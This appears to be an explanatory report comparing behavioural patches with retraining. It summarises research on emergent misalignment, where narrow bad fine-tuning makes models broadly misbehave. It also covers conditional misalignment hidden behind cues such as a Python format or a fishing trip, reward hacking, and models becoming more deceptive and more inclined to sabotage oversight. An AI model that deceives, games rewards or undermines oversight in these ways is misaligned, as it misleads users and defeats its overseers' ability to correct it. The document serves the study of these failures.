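A developer can keep a list of patches with the date, purpose and author of each. Anyone who wants to know why the assistant refuses a certain question can look up the relevant patch, switch it off and see whether the answer changes. After retraining, the developer has the training data and test results but no such list, and can't point to the part of the weights that holds the new lesson about medicines, or remove that lesson and keep the rest.

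A list of patches helps people describe a system's goals when the patches are filters or prompt instructions, which can be read or tested separately. It helps less with steering vectors and adapters, because it records only what each patch was meant to do. Ong and colleagues found that steering towards one behaviour typically changes many others, so the entry "makes the assistant more thorough" could be true and still leave out most of the patch's effects.

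The list also describes only the changes, like a list of amendments that has to be read alongside the original law. If nobody can describe the base model's aims, a perfect record of thirty patches won't describe them.

Retraining can begin with a description of the model's goals, as when Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution. If the training works, the developer has a model that fits a readable description. But according to Lindsey, such efforts often change Claude's character only in narrow contexts, so the developer shouldn't assume that the training worked. A constitution can describe a model as inaccurately as a list of patches can, so a developer comparing a patched model with a retrained one should test each against its description.

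### How narrow training can change a whole character

The best reason to think that training affects something like a character is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. In the original experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of its security flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, about 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and about half of GPT-4.1's.

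In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, although a reward gives the model much less information than a written example does.

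They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and compared them before and after the bad training. From the thousand or so features whose activation had increased most, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when used for steering. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text that quotes morally dubious characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona's direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

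In the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. It also rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, though the ordinary test still detected no misalignment at that level. A developer could use such a feature as an early warning after training an adapter or a new model. But Wang and colleagues note that their task was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

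In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and brought misaligned ones close to normal. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The bad training therefore seems to strengthen characters the model had already learned from its earlier training text.

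Attributing the misbehaviour to one bad character is too simple, however. Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. For example, the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misbehaviour from 21 to 10 percent, so something else must have produced the rest.

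### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text often means predicting what a particular person would say. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Every training example is evidence about this character, so one can predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer.

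The reasoning works like updating a belief. Suppose the model starts with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer writes insecure code without warning half the time, and a careful one does so 1 percent of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34 percent. After two, it is about 96 percent. (The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation.)

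This also explains *inoculation prompting*, where the developer changes the training prompts to ask for the insecure code. A careful programmer and a malicious one would both supply insecure code when asked, so the answer is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues also mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, since a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

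Under this model, a filter that blocks questions about medicines gives no evidence about the Assistant's character, because it involves no training. An adapter trained to refuse the same questions does, and it might suggest a character who cares about safety or one who is merely unhelpful. The AI may then act that way on other subjects. So a patch in the weights can change a character the developer meant to leave alone, though a well-explained answer might improve it.

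Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The underlying model might have aims that the Assistant's character doesn't capture, and later training might weaken the link with characters from pretraining. Training that rewards bad behaviour also doesn't always cause broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat for rewards and sometimes found new ways of cheating in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. When Wang and colleagues rewarded cheating on real programming problems, they found no broad misalignment on their main test, but the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

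### Repairs that work on the usual test

A few thousand bad examples can change a model's character, and good examples might reverse the change. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the score to 0.5 percent.

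This is encouraging for retraining, since a small amount of good data improved behaviour far outside its subject. But on a wider set of tests, rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal even after longer training. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, without undoing what the model learned from the bad data.

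Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models could then pass the usual tests of emergent misalignment, but they misbehaved again when the prompt contained cues related to code, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

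Mixing good and bad examples in one training run produced the same pattern. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent of the same questions when the system prompt asked for the Python format. In another experiment, 20 percent of the examples were recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

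In models trained with inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself could also trigger the misbehaviour, as could prompts that resembled it but had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples with written reasoning, generally reduced the problem without removing it.

These results show that retraining can produce exceptions at least as strange as those of any filter. If a system is helpful and honest except on fishing trips, its aims are hard to describe well, and no list of patches would have warned the developer about the exception. The results don't prove that OpenAI's repair would fail, because Dubiński and colleagues used general chat for their repair, while Wang and colleagues got their best result from secure code. A repair in the original subject may well remove more of the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the repairs worthwhile,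 since they often eliminated the misbehaviour when no cue was present and reduced it when one was.

### Whether small adapters cause broader changes

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposes that a smaller change to the weights can have a broader effect. Cundy and others at FAR.AI, a research organisation, suspected that a LoRA adapter has too little capacity to learn a new skill in detail, so the easiest way for it to produce insecure code is to strengthen a character who would write such code anyway. Cundy compares this to method acting.

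If so, misalignment should be low at very small ranks, where the adapter can learn almost nothing, and at very large ones, where it can learn the task itself. Cundy trained adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each, on a model with 32 billion weights. On average, misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, but the rate was only around 2 percent, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. For ranks above 192, Cundy had to store the model's weights less precisely to save memory, so rank was not the only difference between the runs.

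*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* tested the idea on a related model, Qwen2.5-32B, and also fine-tuned all of the model's weights, which Cundy couldn't do. The table shows what share of all answers were fluent but misaligned.

| Training data | What the training changed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Insecure code | Adapter, rank 8 | 7.4% |
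| Insecure code | Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Insecure code | Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | All weights | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | All weights | About 22% |

The rows on insecure code support Cundy's main idea, although misalignment was highest at rank 1 rather than at a middle rank. Each adapter figure comes from a single run. Over four other runs, the rank-32 adapter averaged 3.4 percent, and one run showed almost no effect. In versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at about 2 percent or less whatever the rank.

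The last row shows that the training method alone doesn't determine how widely the trained behaviour spreads. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the effects of training on insecure code stayed narrow, but those of training on bad medical advice spread widely. The paper's explanation is that a model with enough capacity will learn a task separately if the task is far from its representation of a bad character, as subtly faulty code is. Openly harmful advice is so close to that representation that the model learns both together.

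These experiments used harmful data, whereas a patch normally uses good answers, so they don't show that adapters are dangerous and full fine-tuning is safe. Nobody knows whether a small safety adapter strengthens a good character in the same way. But the adapter with the fewest weights changed the model's behaviour most widely, so a patch's small size is not a reason to expect its effects to be narrow.

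### Coherence as patches accumulate

None of the experiments described so far adds behavioural patches one at a time and measures coherence after each. The studies of long series of edits measure whether the facts and the model's general abilities survive. The experiments on emergent misalignment change a model's character once and sometimes repair it once. These studies therefore don't test the claim that thirty patches make a system's aims harder to describe, or the claim that retraining avoids this, though both are plausible.

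The experiment would not be very expensive. Researchers could take a model with thirty known faults, patch one copy fault by fault, and retrain another on broad data that includes corrections for all thirty. They would run the before-and-after test on the original model, on the retrained copy, and on the patched copy after every five patches, for a total of 28,000 trials. If the number of exceptions in the description grew steadily with the number of patches, developers could plan for it. If it stayed low for twenty patches and then rose sharply, as the damage from factual edits did, they would need to know in advance where the sharp rise begins.
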